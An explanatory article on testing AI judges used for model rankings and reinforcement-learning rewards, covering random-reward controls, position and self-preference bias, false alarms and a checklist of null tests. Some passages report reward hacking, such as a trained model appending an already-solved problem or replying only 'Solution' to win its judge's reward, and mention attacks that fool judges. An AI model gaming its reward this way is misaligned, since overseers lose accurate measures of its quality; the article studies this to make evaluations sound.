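Developers often cite a trained model's improvement as evidence that the judge's rewards were good. The training equivalent of a null test is to repeat the training with coin flips in place of the judge, keep everything else the same, and see how much the model still improves.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) showed why this control is necessary. According to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), random rewards produced large gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, through a bias in GRPO's clipping rule. With a common setting, the rule stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by more than 20% in the direction of the push. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the lower limit is 0.72, but the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, but the rule can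 stop only the downward pushes. For a token with a probability of 0.1, the limits are 0.08 and 0.12, and both can take effect. On balance, random rewards can therefore strengthen the model's existing tendencies. If those tendencies suit the test, the model's score rises even though the rewards contain no information.

Gains can also be illusory for simpler reasons. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) argued in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* that some reported improvements relied on faulty scores for the untrained model. Wu and colleagues, cited by Zhang, also point to unequal computing budgets, extra attempts and test questions leaking into the training data. A random-reward run helps here too, because a developer can compare the two trained models without relying on the untrained model's score.

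In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) ran this control for an AI judge. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to check each step of a math solution, without giving it correct answers to learn from. They then used its yes-or-no verdicts as rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows the average accuracy on MATH-500 and two years of AIME problems.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
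|---|---|
| Coin flip | 29.7% (no change from the start) |
| Match with the correct answer | 38% |
| AI judge | 41.1% |

The judge's 11-point lead over the coin flip is good evidence that its verdicts carried useful information. Its 3-point lead over rewards based on the correct answers is weaker evidence, because each AIME set has only 30 problems and one more solved problem in either set raises the average by about 1.1 points.

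Random rewards produced no gain in this experiment, unlike in Shao and colleagues' work. Rahman and colleagues had first fine-tuned their model on 113,000 worked solutions, which may already have produced the behavior that random rewards would otherwise have strengthened. The effect of random rewards seems to depend on the model and its earlier training, so developers need to run the control in their own setup.

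Gwak and Ritter's experiment shows how the control can change a conclusion. They trained a small model on 30 math problems and tested it on CriticBench, which measures how well models identify wrong answers. Accuracy was 1.24 percentage points higher with their adjustment to the reward than without it, and the 95% confidence interval (0.20 to 2.32) excluded zero. But a version trained with random adjustments did just as well, with a difference of 0.00 points (interval −1.00 to 1.00). Across four math and science benchmarks, the model trained with their adjustment scored 1.23 points higher than the random version, but the interval included zero.

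Random scores may be more or less spread out than the real ones, so the two runs can differ in more than one way. Gwak and Ritter suggest a stricter control that shuffles the real adjustments among the majority-agreeing answers in each group. This preserves the distribution of the advantages but breaks the link between each score and its answer. A developer could shuffle a judge's scores in the same way. If the model improves just as much with the shuffled scores, the judge's choices among those answers contributed nothing.

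### Errors that average out and errors that spread

Random errors in rewards do fairly little harm to training. Zhang cites a study by Plesner and colleagues in which training worked almost as well when up to 15% of the pass-or-fail rewards were wrong at random. In the image experiments, reversing 10% of the pairwise verdicts lowered the benchmark score from 69.5 to 67.9, which was well above the result with separate scores. A judge that picks at random between equal answers mostly wastes training effort.

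Errors that recur don't cancel out. Zhang tested how such errors affect models trained to write code, using test suites instead of AI judges. A weak suite can accept the same wrong program every time. Some models were trained on rewards from the original tests for 250 programming tasks, and others on rewards from much more thorough tests. The original tests inflated the reward by about 8 percentage points, and nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs were confirmed to contain bugs. But on new tasks, the models trained with the thorough tests scored only 0.2 points higher, and the analysis ruled out a gap larger than about 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training.

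This seems to conflict with the collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw, where a recurring error ruined the model. Scale may explain part of the difference, since Zhang's main experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and only 400 training steps. But the errors also differed in how widely they applied. A weak test suite accepts a particular wrong program for one task, and learning to write that program earns no reward on other tasks. The word "Solution" earned a reward on many questions, so each success made the model more likely to give the same reply to the others.

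Rahman and colleagues' judge had a weakness of the second kind. Their model learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved to its replies. The judge graded that problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the actual questions fell to nearly zero. The researchers stopped this by giving no reward to replies that contained more than one answer or any text after the answer. When they based part of the reward on the share of correct steps, the model split simple operations into many steps.

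A stable surface preference also applies to almost every prompt. A judge that favors markdown between equally good answers rewards it in both travel posts and math solutions, so the model can learn to use it everywhere. Once all the answers in a group use markdown, that preference no longer separates them. If their quality is still equal, the advantage goes to answers with some other feature the judge favors.

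## Published rankings and judges in use

Most people see an AI judge's verdicts as a leaderboard or a dashboard. Nobody has established the right verdict for each comparison behind it, or which pairs were equal, so researchers can't calculate a false preference rate from the records. They can still look for contradictions, such as a winner that changes when the answers swap places. But a judge with a steady bias may produce no contradictions. To detect that kind of error, researchers need an answer key, a control comparison or people who check the verdicts.

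### Do verdicts follow the judge's own rubric?

A judge's overall verdict may contradict its scores on the separate criteria. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) looked for this contradiction on Arena-Hard-Auto. They instructed the judge to compare two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, consider how much each criterion mattered for the question, and then give an overall verdict on a five-point scale, calling a tie when in doubt.

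The researchers then fitted a regression to thousands of verdicts:

overall verdict = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + β₂ × completeness + … + β₅ × style + error.

A second version added squares and products of the scores. The R² of the better-fitting version is the share of the variation in overall verdicts that the five scores account for, and the table shows the remaining share, 1 − R².

| Judge | Variation the rubric scores don't explain |
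|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks can produce high-confidence rankings that are largely noise. But unexplained variation isn't necessarily random. The prompt lets the judge weigh the criteria differently for each question, so it might give the most weight to correctness for a math problem and to style for a poem. A regression that uses one set of weights for every question would leave this variation unexplained, even if the judge followed its instructions perfectly. Repeating each comparison would show how much of the unexplained variation is random.

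Parsing failures may also have contributed. When the program couldn't extract a score, it recorded "no preference", so many of DeepSeek's apparent ties were unreadable replies. The program failed to extract 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's scores in the two settings without reasoning and about 40% in its worst setting, but less than 0.1% of GPT-4o-mini's.

A high R² would not show that the judge applied the rubric well, either. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93. Good models tend to do well on everything, which explains some of this, but completeness and conciseness should often conflict. The judge may be forming one overall impression and basing all five scores on it. The prompt may also link the criteria, since it states that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

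### Why a ranking looks cleaner than its verdicts

The same regression had an R² of 0.998 after the benchmark's Elo-style fit. Feuer and colleagues argue that the fit hides the uncertainty in the verdicts.

Averaging alone can produce most of that change. Suppose the models' true average scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and each verdict adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In a single verdict, real differences between models account for 0.09/1.09, or 8%, of the variance. Averaging over 500 questions cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.002, so real differences account for 0.09/0.092, or 98%.

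The regression on the final ranking appears to use one data point per model, and no set contained more than 12 models. With 12 points, five predictors unrelated to the ranking would explain 45% of the variance on average. The version with squares and products has 20 terms, enough to fit any 12 points perfectly. The 0.998 is therefore poor evidence that the ranking is good or that it is bad.

Averaging removes random noise but not a consistent bias toward one model's style, as in the earlier 805-question example. A smooth ranking therefore doesn't show whether the judge's remaining preferences are based on quality or layout.

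### Rankings that change with the reference model

Many leaderboards save money by comparing every model with a single reference model. Ranking 20 models this way takes 19 sets of comparisons, instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. This method assumes that if one model does better than another against the reference, the judge would also prefer it when comparing the two directly.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether AI judges rank answers consistently, using AlpacaEval and 20 models. They counted how often the verdicts on three answers to a question formed a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, this happened on 4% of questions when the three models that wrote the answers were far apart in quality and about 8% when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it happened on 21%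 to 23% of questions, whether the models were close or far apart. Picking each winner by coin flip would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much more consistent than chance.

Nearly all of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles involved position bias. Across the four sets of three models that Xu and colleagues examined, the judge produced 180 cycles, and all but two were on questions where swapping the order of the answers changed at least one winner. The researchers cite the two exceptions as evidence that judges also reason inconsistently, but two cases are weak support for that claim.

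When Xu and colleagues averaged the verdicts over all the questions and both orders, no cycles remained among the models. The ranking still depended on the reference model. They used each of the 20 models as the reference in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank in every ranking. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two of these rankings.

For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o split their direct comparisons evenly. GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher with Opus as the reference. With Llama-3-70B as the reference, GPT-4o ranks higher, by about one percentage point.

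A one-point gap is well within sampling error for 805 questions, so some of these changes in rank would occur even if the judge's preferences were perfectly consistent with one another. A move of one place also counts the same as a move of ten. The counts show that close models can easily swap places, but not that the whole ranking is arbitrary.

Comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results makes the ranking independent of any single reference model. With AlpacaEval's length correction, this raised Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.821 to 0.863, which reduces the number of pairs in the wrong order from 17 to 13 out of 190. Changing the prompt helped less. A checklist slightly reduced the number of cycles, while step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but increased cycles. Allowing ties made both position bias and cycles worse.

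*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with newer models. Five open-weight judges compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 questions of Arena-Hard v2.0, making about 866,000 comparisons. The researchers then checked how well each model would have served as the only reference. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, ordered 5 of the 231 pairs differently from the full comparison, while the ranking based on o3, the strongest model, ordered 21 differently.

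A very strong reference model makes many comparisons uninformative. On roughly 500 of the 750 questions, o3 beat every other model, and those results help little in ranking the others. A very weak reference is also uninformative, because nearly every model beats it. Changing the reference moved Kendall's tau with the human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, while changing the judge moved it by 0.18.

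The benchmark is also too small to separate close models. The researchers calculate that reliably detecting a 55% to 45% advantage takes 617 questions on which the two models get different verdicts against the reference. With o3 as the reference, only 45% of questions meet that condition, so the benchmark would need 1,372 questions.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a question "informative" when the judge gives models different verdicts on it, and they recommend choosing a reference that produces many such questions. But a judge that picks winners at random between equal answers also gives models different verdicts. A high share of informative questions is therefore useful only if the differences are real, and the share can't show whether they are. Agreement with the full comparison can't show this either, because the same judge produced both rankings.

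### Rankings checked against an answer key

Remeli and Hardt avoided this circularity by checking judges' rankings against accuracy, and their results were much more favorable to AI judges. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order on four of the five benchmarks.

On the fifth, a set of short factual questions named SimpleQA, the figure was 20%. The judge itself answers only 4.9% of those questions correctly. When it marked each answer right or wrong instead of comparing two, it put 38% of the model pairs in the wrong order. Comparison was more reliable than marking for three of the four weak judges tested. The exception was Gemma 3 27B, whose marking errors happened to match the models' true ranking.

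Correcting for length, formatting and a preference for the judge's own model family changed the rankings little. Excluding pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong, which requires an answer key, reduced the share of misordered models from 7.4% to 3.4% on GSM8K and from 7.7% to 3.8% on a mixed set of reasoning tasks.

These results are compatible with noisy verdicts, but the conditions were favorable. Remeli and Hardt removed models until the rest were at least one percentage point apart in accuracy, although they report that this filter had little effect on the correlation. It is unknown whether the same agreement holds for travel posts or business advice, which have no answer key. A ranking also can't show that every model on it is bad at the task.

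### Do judges favor their own answers?

Several studies report that judges prefer answers they wrote themselves. A judge's own answer may be the better one, so recent studies look at questions where it is worse and count a vote for it as self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that this leaves another explanation. A judge that got a question wrong may not know enough to recognize the right answer, and might vote for anyone's wrong answer. The missing control is to replace the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and compare it with the same correct one. If s is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer, then

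self-preference = s(judge's own wrong answer) − s(another model's wrong answer).

If the judge is merely unsure, the difference between the two probabilities should be close to zero. For tasks without a single correct answer, such as summarization, the researchers used ratings from other models to decide which answer was worse.

Applying the control to 37,448 pairs from earlier experiments removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The table gives five examples, with the middle column calculated from the other two.

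| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, math | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, exam questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

GPT-4 seems to favor its own inferior summaries about half the time without the control, but with it, GPT-4 judges its own summaries more harshly than other models' inferior ones. The larger Qwen models still favored their own answers on several tasks, so the control doesn't eliminate self-preference. The math result for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 questions.

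The 89.6% average slightly overstates the reduction. When a judge favored the other model's wrong answer, as Llama-3.1-8B did, the calculation gives a reduction of more than 100%. Capping those cases at 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

Two wrong answers can also be wrong to different degrees, so the replacement might be more or less convincing than the original. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and found consistent results.

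A second reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), used a different control to test whether each model had an extra preference for its own writing. It revisited a 2025 study in which Laurito and colleagues reported that language models prefer product descriptions, paper abstracts and film summaries written by models to those written by people. The same five models wrote the machine versions and made the choices. On products, models chose their own text over the human one 78.8% of the time, and chose other models' text over the human one 77.5% of the time.

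Across all three kinds of text, the extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counted as the author in all 120 possible ways, and 14% of them produced an extra preference at least this large. The effect would have been highly significant in a conventional analysis that treated each choice as independent. The design had a 97% chance of detecting an extra preference of 5 points, so a large one is unlikely, but a small one remains possible. In the runs that recorded position, the choosers picked the same slot regardless of which text was in it for a median of 40% of items.

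The original finding still holds after this reanalysis. The models all prefer model-written text, and the control shows only that they have little or no additional preference for their own. Both reanalyses apply the logic of a null test to research on judges. Before attributing a judge's choice to authorship, a researcher has to know how the judge chooses when it is not the author.

### A school platform with mostly false alarms

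MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students, uses AI judges to look for faults in its products' answers. Each judge checks a single answer for one fault, such as a factual error or excessive praise, and flags failures for an analyst to review. These judges don't compare pairs of answers, so their typical error is a false alarm rather than a false preference, though in both cases the judge reports something that isn't there.

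*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how most flags came to be false alarms. Over six months, the judges returned a fail on about 140,000 of 2.5 million checks, and a second AI judge disagreed with 94% of those fails. At least one judge was wrong in each of those disagreements, but it could have been the second judge, by being too lenient. In another incident, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy judge, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day. The team had to investigate to establish that the products hadn't become less accurate.

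The clearest figures come from 2,482 synthetic test cases, which the team ran through 21 judges before and after revising them:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real faults among them | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (share of flags that were real) | 0.6% | 48.9% |

Real faults were so rare that the original judges had such low precision even though they didn't raise false alarms very often. The 21 judges gave about 52,000 verdicts on these cases, and 3,978 (7.6%) were false alarms. If one answer in 1,000 has a fault and the judge catches every one, a 7.6% false alarm rate means that only about 1.3% of flags are real.

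The team let many judges flag an answer only if they failed it on every one of up to five runs, chose a different judge model for some faults, and rewrote most of the rubrics so that minor or debatable problems would pass. For instance, the old rule on excessive praise could fail an answer for three phrases of praise. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must visibly displace educational content. The judge that looked for shallow answers flagged 54.7% of the test cases before the changes and 0.12% after them.

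Repeated runs mainly remove unstable flags. An answer that fails half the time has only a 3% chance of failing five times in a row, but one that the judge consistently misreads will fail every time. When the team tested repetition alone on three of the judges, flags fell by about 40% if three fails were required instead of one, so most of the flags recurred. Requiring five fails also misses more real faults, because a judge that catches a fault on 90% of single runs will catch it on all five only 59% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues think the new rubrics made the most difference, though they didn't test each change separately.

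The improvement in precision is too large to be an artifact, but its exact size is uncertain because the team checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand. The team also tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases it used to measure them, so precision could be lower on new material.

To check that the judges hadn't simply become lenient, the team wrote 570 answers with severe, obvious faults. The revised judges caught all of them, including some that the originals had missed. But each judge faced only 12 to 79 such cases, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. The set also contains no moderate or borderline faults, which softer rubrics and unanimous votes are most likely to let through, so how many of those the revised judges miss is unknown.

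## Which checks a judge should pass before its verdicts are used

MagicSchool's team checked its revised judges for false alarms and missed faults. A judge that compares answers needs both checks too, with null tests for false alarms and positive controls for missed faults.

### Eight tests in order

The order of the tests matters because an early fault can distort the later results. Each test should use the judge's real prompt, parser and settings.

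| Test | Input | Expected verdict | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Valid output | Ordinary pairs | A reply the parser can read | The parser may be producing some of the verdicts |
| 2. Identical text | The same answer in both slots | Tie | The judge favors a slot or picks at random |
| 3. Blank text | Empty strings or spaces in both slots | Tie, or no credit | The system mishandles unusual input |
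| 4. Fixed off-topic text | A canned text against a real answer, then against another canned text | The real answer wins; two canned texts tie or get no credit | The judge rewards text that ignores the question |
| 5. Equal quality | Two different but equally good answers, in both orders | Tie both times | Position bias, a stable surface preference or random picking |
| 6. Cosmetic perturbation | An answer against an edited copy of itself, in both orders | Tie both times | A preference for the edited feature |
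| 7. Positive control | A pair with a known difference, in both orders | The better answer wins both times | The judge misses real differences |
| 8. Plain repeat | A sample of all these pairs, with the prompt unchanged | The same verdict each time | Single verdicts are partly luck |

The first check is for unreadable replies, because a careless parser can turn them into ties, which would look like success in a null test. Usami and colleagues set a limit of 1% invalid replies. They set aside all 612 comparisons from Devstral Small 2, which broke the required format 211 times by wrapping its verdict in the markup that chat programs use to display code. It did this in 188 of 306 replies with a neutral prompt but only 23 of 306 with a strict one. A more forgiving parser would have read these replies, but it would also have changed the judge configuration, so a tester should choose the parser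 before seeing any results.

A tester should also count refusals separately from unreadable replies, as Bellibatlu and colleagues do. A judge that refuses to compare two answers about poisons, for example, needs a different fix from one that writes broken output.

If the prompt doesn't allow ties, the tests with no correct winner need another measure, such as how often the judge picks each slot. Over 100 identical pairs, a judge with no slot preference should pick each slot about 50 times, with a standard deviation of 5 if its picks are independent. A 70–30 split would be clear evidence of position bias.

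The tester should report results for blank pairs separately from those for identical text, because pooling the two made Llama-3.1-8B look unreliable on ordinary answers. If the system rejects blank answers before they reach the judge, the tester should test that filter instead.

The canned texts should be unrelated to the question, such as a pancake recipe in reply to a tax question. If both texts are wrong but attempt the question, the judge may reasonably prefer the one that is closer to being correct. If the judge scores one answer at a time, the tester shows it a canned text alone and counts how often it gives the text credit. This single-answer test matters most for judges used in training, because a judge that rarely prefers a canned text to a real answer can still accept one that it sees alone.

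Equal-quality pairs are the hardest to build. A program can certify some, such as two pieces of code that give the same output on every allowed input. For ordinary prose, several people must compare the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the tester keeps only the pairs they agree are equal. If the judge still picks winners, the tester can repeat the comparisons to rule out luck and use the four order-swap outcomes described earlier to help separate position bias from a stable preference.

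The tester should make cosmetic edits one at a time, because if an edit makes an answer longer and also adds markdown, the tester can't tell which change affected the verdict. Testing for length bias requires edited copies too, since the correlation between length and verdicts on ordinary pairs can miss it. Norman and colleagues measured that correlation for 21 judges on MT-Bench, found values below 0.011, and concluded that length bias no longer needs much attention. But when Soumik gave some of the same models padded copies of answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose correlation was 0.0009, had a net preference of 24 points for the longer version.

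The near-zero correlations are also odd. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that the people who voted on MT-Bench chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. Judges that mostly agree with those people should therefore show a clear correlation with length, even if they have no bias.

The repeats come last because they draw on every other kind of pair. They also provide the baseline for measuring the effect of the edits. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs with response caching off. Otherwise the software may return a stored reply, and the judge will seem perfectly consistent because it ran only once.

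### Positive controls that a bad judge can't pass

A positive control should include large differences as well as small ones, such as one missing requirement, one wrong step in a calculation or one unsupported claim. A test with only large differences would have missed the main weakness described earlier for Qwen2.5-32B with a strict prompt.

Judges that score single answers should be tested on both examples that should pass and examples that should fail. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research center at the National University of Singapore, reports that 14 judges accepted more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of wrong ones. A model's Elo rating didn't predict how well it caught wrong outputs.

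Testing a judge only on violations can also mislead. When Dev and colleagues tested judges on records of AI agents, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 violations and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14. But on 16 records edited to satisfy the rubric, Claude judged 15 correctly and Gemini 12. Testing only violations would have made Gemini look better, though each judge made six errors overall.

The test set also needs checking. Bellibatlu and colleagues publish how well simple rules do on their benchmark, such as always picking A, picking the longer answer, or picking the passage that shares more words with the question. If such a rule scores well, a high score from a judge is poor evidence that it can assess quality. They learned this from their own mistakes, since the right answer always came first in one version of the benchmark, and a later draft assigned the prompt wordings in a way that gave away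 the answers.

By the same logic, the full procedure must reject a program that always replies "tie", and only the positive controls can reject it.

### Attack tests and checks during training

The eight tests assume that nobody is trying to fool the judge. Evaluators also need attack tests when a company gains from its leaderboard rank or an author gains from a text's score. In these tests, the tester, or preferably an outside team, searches for texts that win without answering the question. The search should start from the judge's real template, since keeping the template private gave little protection against the null-model attack.

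In training, the model itself does the searching, without any intent to cheat. A test on the starting model's answers covers texts that the model may soon stop writing. Developers should therefore repeat the tests during the run with fresh answers from the current model. Three additions are useful:

- Give the judge the model's most common opening phrases as complete replies. This would have exposed the run in which replies shrank to "Solution".
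- Have people, or a program where possible, check a sample of the answers with the highest rewards, where wrongly rewarded answers collect.
- Compare the reward with an independent measure of quality. If the reward rises while the other measure stays flat, the model may be learning what the judge likes.

Another reason to refresh checks on pairs is that training makes a model's answers more alike. The judge then compares more pairs that differ little in quality, and false preferences, even at a rate that did little harm at the start, may come to supply much of the reward signal. Omitting GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces that harm, but developers still need to know the false preference rate.

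### How many pairs are enough

A judge that makes no errors on ten identical pairs may still have a high false preference rate. If its true rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors on n independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a judge makes no errors on ten pairs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 26%. The bound falls below 5% after 59 pairs without an error, and below 1% after 299. Dividing 3 by the number of pairs gives nearly the same answer.

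Requiring a perfect score has a cost, because a good judge can fail by bad luck. A judge with a true rate of 1% has a 45% chance of making at least one error on 59 pairs. Larger tests can allow a few errors and still show that the rate is below 5%:

| Errors allowed | Pairs needed | Chance that a judge with a true rate of 1% fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 45% |
| 1 | 93 | 24% |
| 2 | 124 | 13% |
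| 3 | 153 | 7% |

The tester has to fix the number of pairs in advance, because adding pairs until the judge passes would make the bound too optimistic. Usami and colleagues didn't certify gpt-oss-120b with the neutral prompt because it made two errors on 102 identical pairs, and the table shows that a test allowing two errors needs 124.

The formula requires independent pairs, so asking about the same pair 59 times doesn't count as 59 pairs. Swapping two identical answers doesn't create a second pair either, because the prompt stays the same. When the answers differ, the verdicts from the two orders are related, so the tester should count them as one pair. The pairs should also resemble the judge's real work, since the bound applies only to the kind of material tested.

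How low a judge's false-preference rate must be depends on how its verdicts will be used. By the win-rate formula given earlier, a 5% rate raises a model's win rate by 1.25 percentage points (0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5) if half of all comparisons are between equal answers and every false preference goes to that model. That increase is tolerable when the leading models are ten points apart, but not when they are one point apart.

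### One kind of task, one configuration

A judge can pass a check overall and still fail on the one task an evaluator cares about. In Usami and colleagues' 485-item test, the judge's success rate with the strict prompt was 38% on instruction following and 88% on everything else. The neutral prompt raised the rate on instruction following only to 59%. The null test did not detect this weakness, because the judge made no errors on identical pairs in any subject.

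A judge's rank also changes with the task. Norman and colleagues ranked their 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, and on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. The MT-Bench scores were so close that small differences moved a judge several places, but on JudgeBench Llama was far behind the leaders.

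Testers should therefore report each task type separately. Testing six types with 59 identical pairs each takes 354 pairs, which a program can easily make from existing answers. Positive controls and equal-quality pairs take much more work. Testers who can't make them for every task type can limit the judge to the types it passed.

Results also don't carry over between configurations, even within a model family. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of verdicts for slot A was within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 12.5 points away. The report should name the full judge configuration, and the judge should be retested if any part of it changes.

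Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without notice, and Usami and colleagues could verify only the model name that a service reported, not the model behind it. An evaluator can check for such changes by running a small fixed set of null pairs and positive controls every week. A sudden change in the results is a reason to repeat the full procedure before trusting new rankings.

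### Choosing between a neutral and a strict prompt

A strict prompt usually trades wrong choices for ties, so the better prompt depends on what a tie costs. Usami and colleagues' neutral prompt asks for a tie if the answers are "substantially equivalent in overall quality". Their strict prompt asks for a winner only when one answer has a "material quality advantage", and for a tie when the evidence is insufficient. They tested both on 102 pairs with a known better answer, each in both orders, which gives 204 verdicts per prompt. Each cell shows the count for the neutral prompt, then the count for the strict one:

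| Judge | Right | Tie | Wrong | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 168 → 120 | 1 → 67 | 35 → 16 | 0 → 1 |
| Qwen3.6 | 178 → 162 | 3 → 14 | 23 → 28 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3.8 | 185 → 183 | 1 → 2 | 18 → 19 | 0 → 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 182 → 177 | 12 → 15 | 10 → 12 | 0 → 0 |

For Qwen2.5-32B, let a wrong choice cost 1 and a tie cost t, and count the invalid reply as a wrong choice. The total costs are then

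neutral = 35 + t

strict = 17 + 67t.

If a tie is t times as bad as a wrong choice, the strict prompt is worth using only when 17 + 67t is less than 35 + t, which means t must be below 18/66, or about 0.27.

| What happens after a tie | Cost of a tie | Neutral | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides, at a tenth of the cost of a wrong choice | 0.1 | 35.1 | 23.7 |
| A program picks at random | 0.5 | 35.5 | 50.5 |
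| The tie is as bad as a wrong choice | 1 | 36 | 84 |

A random pick between two unequal answers is wrong half the time, so its penalty is 0.5. A ranking that counts ties as half a win has the same average penalty, so the neutral prompt suits both uses better. The strict prompt makes sense when a person can review the ties cheaply.

However, one answer was better in all 102 pairs, so the calculation leaves out the main benefit of a strict prompt, which is fewer false preferences between equal answers. In Usami and colleagues' earlier experiment, a stricter prompt cut Qwen2.5-32B's false preference rate on equal pairs from 25.8% to zero. Suppose those rates applied here, with a penalty of 0.5 for a tie between unequal answers and the same penalty for a false preference as for a wrong choice. The strict prompt would then have the lower total penalty once more than about 22% of comparisons were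 between equal answers. This is only a rough guide because the two experiments used different prompts and answers. But since the better prompt depends on the share of near-equal pairs, evaluators need to estimate that share in their own comparisons.

The limit of 0.27 is also uncertain, because it comes from a difference of 18 wrong choices on 102 pairs. If the true difference were 8, the limit would be about 0.12. The strict prompt's effect also depended on the order of the answers. Qwen2.5-32B's success rate fell from 87% to 46% in one order, but only from 78% to 72% in the other.

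The trade-off didn't appear in the other three judges. With the strict prompt, each declared more ties and made more wrong choices, so on these pairs the strict prompt was worse however heavily ties are penalized. For Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b, the differences are only a few verdicts and could be due to chance. Qwen3.6 gave 16 fewer right answers. Telling a judge to be cautious doesn't reliably make it more accurate when it chooses a winner.

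### How published guidance compares

Norman and colleagues propose a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" with five steps: correcting agreement for chance, swapping the order, repeating at least three times, testing on at least two kinds of benchmark, and checking for position bias whenever a judge is highly repeatable. The last step is meant to catch judges such as Qwen 3 8B, which had a repeat reliability of 0.992 but was the most position-biased of the 21 judges.

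The correction for chance uses Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of that drop, since 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78 if chance agreement is one third and 0.70 if it is one half. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from putting back the pairs that people called ties, which the 85% leaves out.

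Their limit on position bias is loose. It allows a judge to pick slot A in up to 60% of verdicts, which would give a system that always appears first a win rate of up to 60% against an equal rival. The measure is also an average, so a judge that favors slot A on some questions and slot B on others can score zero. Norman and colleagues run a separate test that reveals this by counting the pairs whose winner changes with the order.

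Google's October 2026 guidance, described in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), recommends repeating the same judgment to measure stability, comparing the judge with human experts using a chance-corrected measure, and using several judges. Google warns that a lenient judge can appear accurate when most of the test answers are good. The AICET figures illustrate this. If 90% of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts 96% of correct answers and catches 25% of wrong ones agrees with the experts 89% of the time, but its kappa is only 0.25.

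Google also recommends giving each judge a single criterion, such as accuracy or tone, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy. But RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting a rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. The study compared five ways of prompting judges that score single answers, using four benchmarks with expert grades. One plain rubric reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. Splitting might still help to diagnose why a score is high, but an evaluator should run the positive controls on both versions before choosing. The RAND team also advises checking a grader against experts in the field before deploying it.

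Google also suggests running at least two models and looking for consensus, but judges can share a bias, as described earlier. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026), an article from Amazon, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

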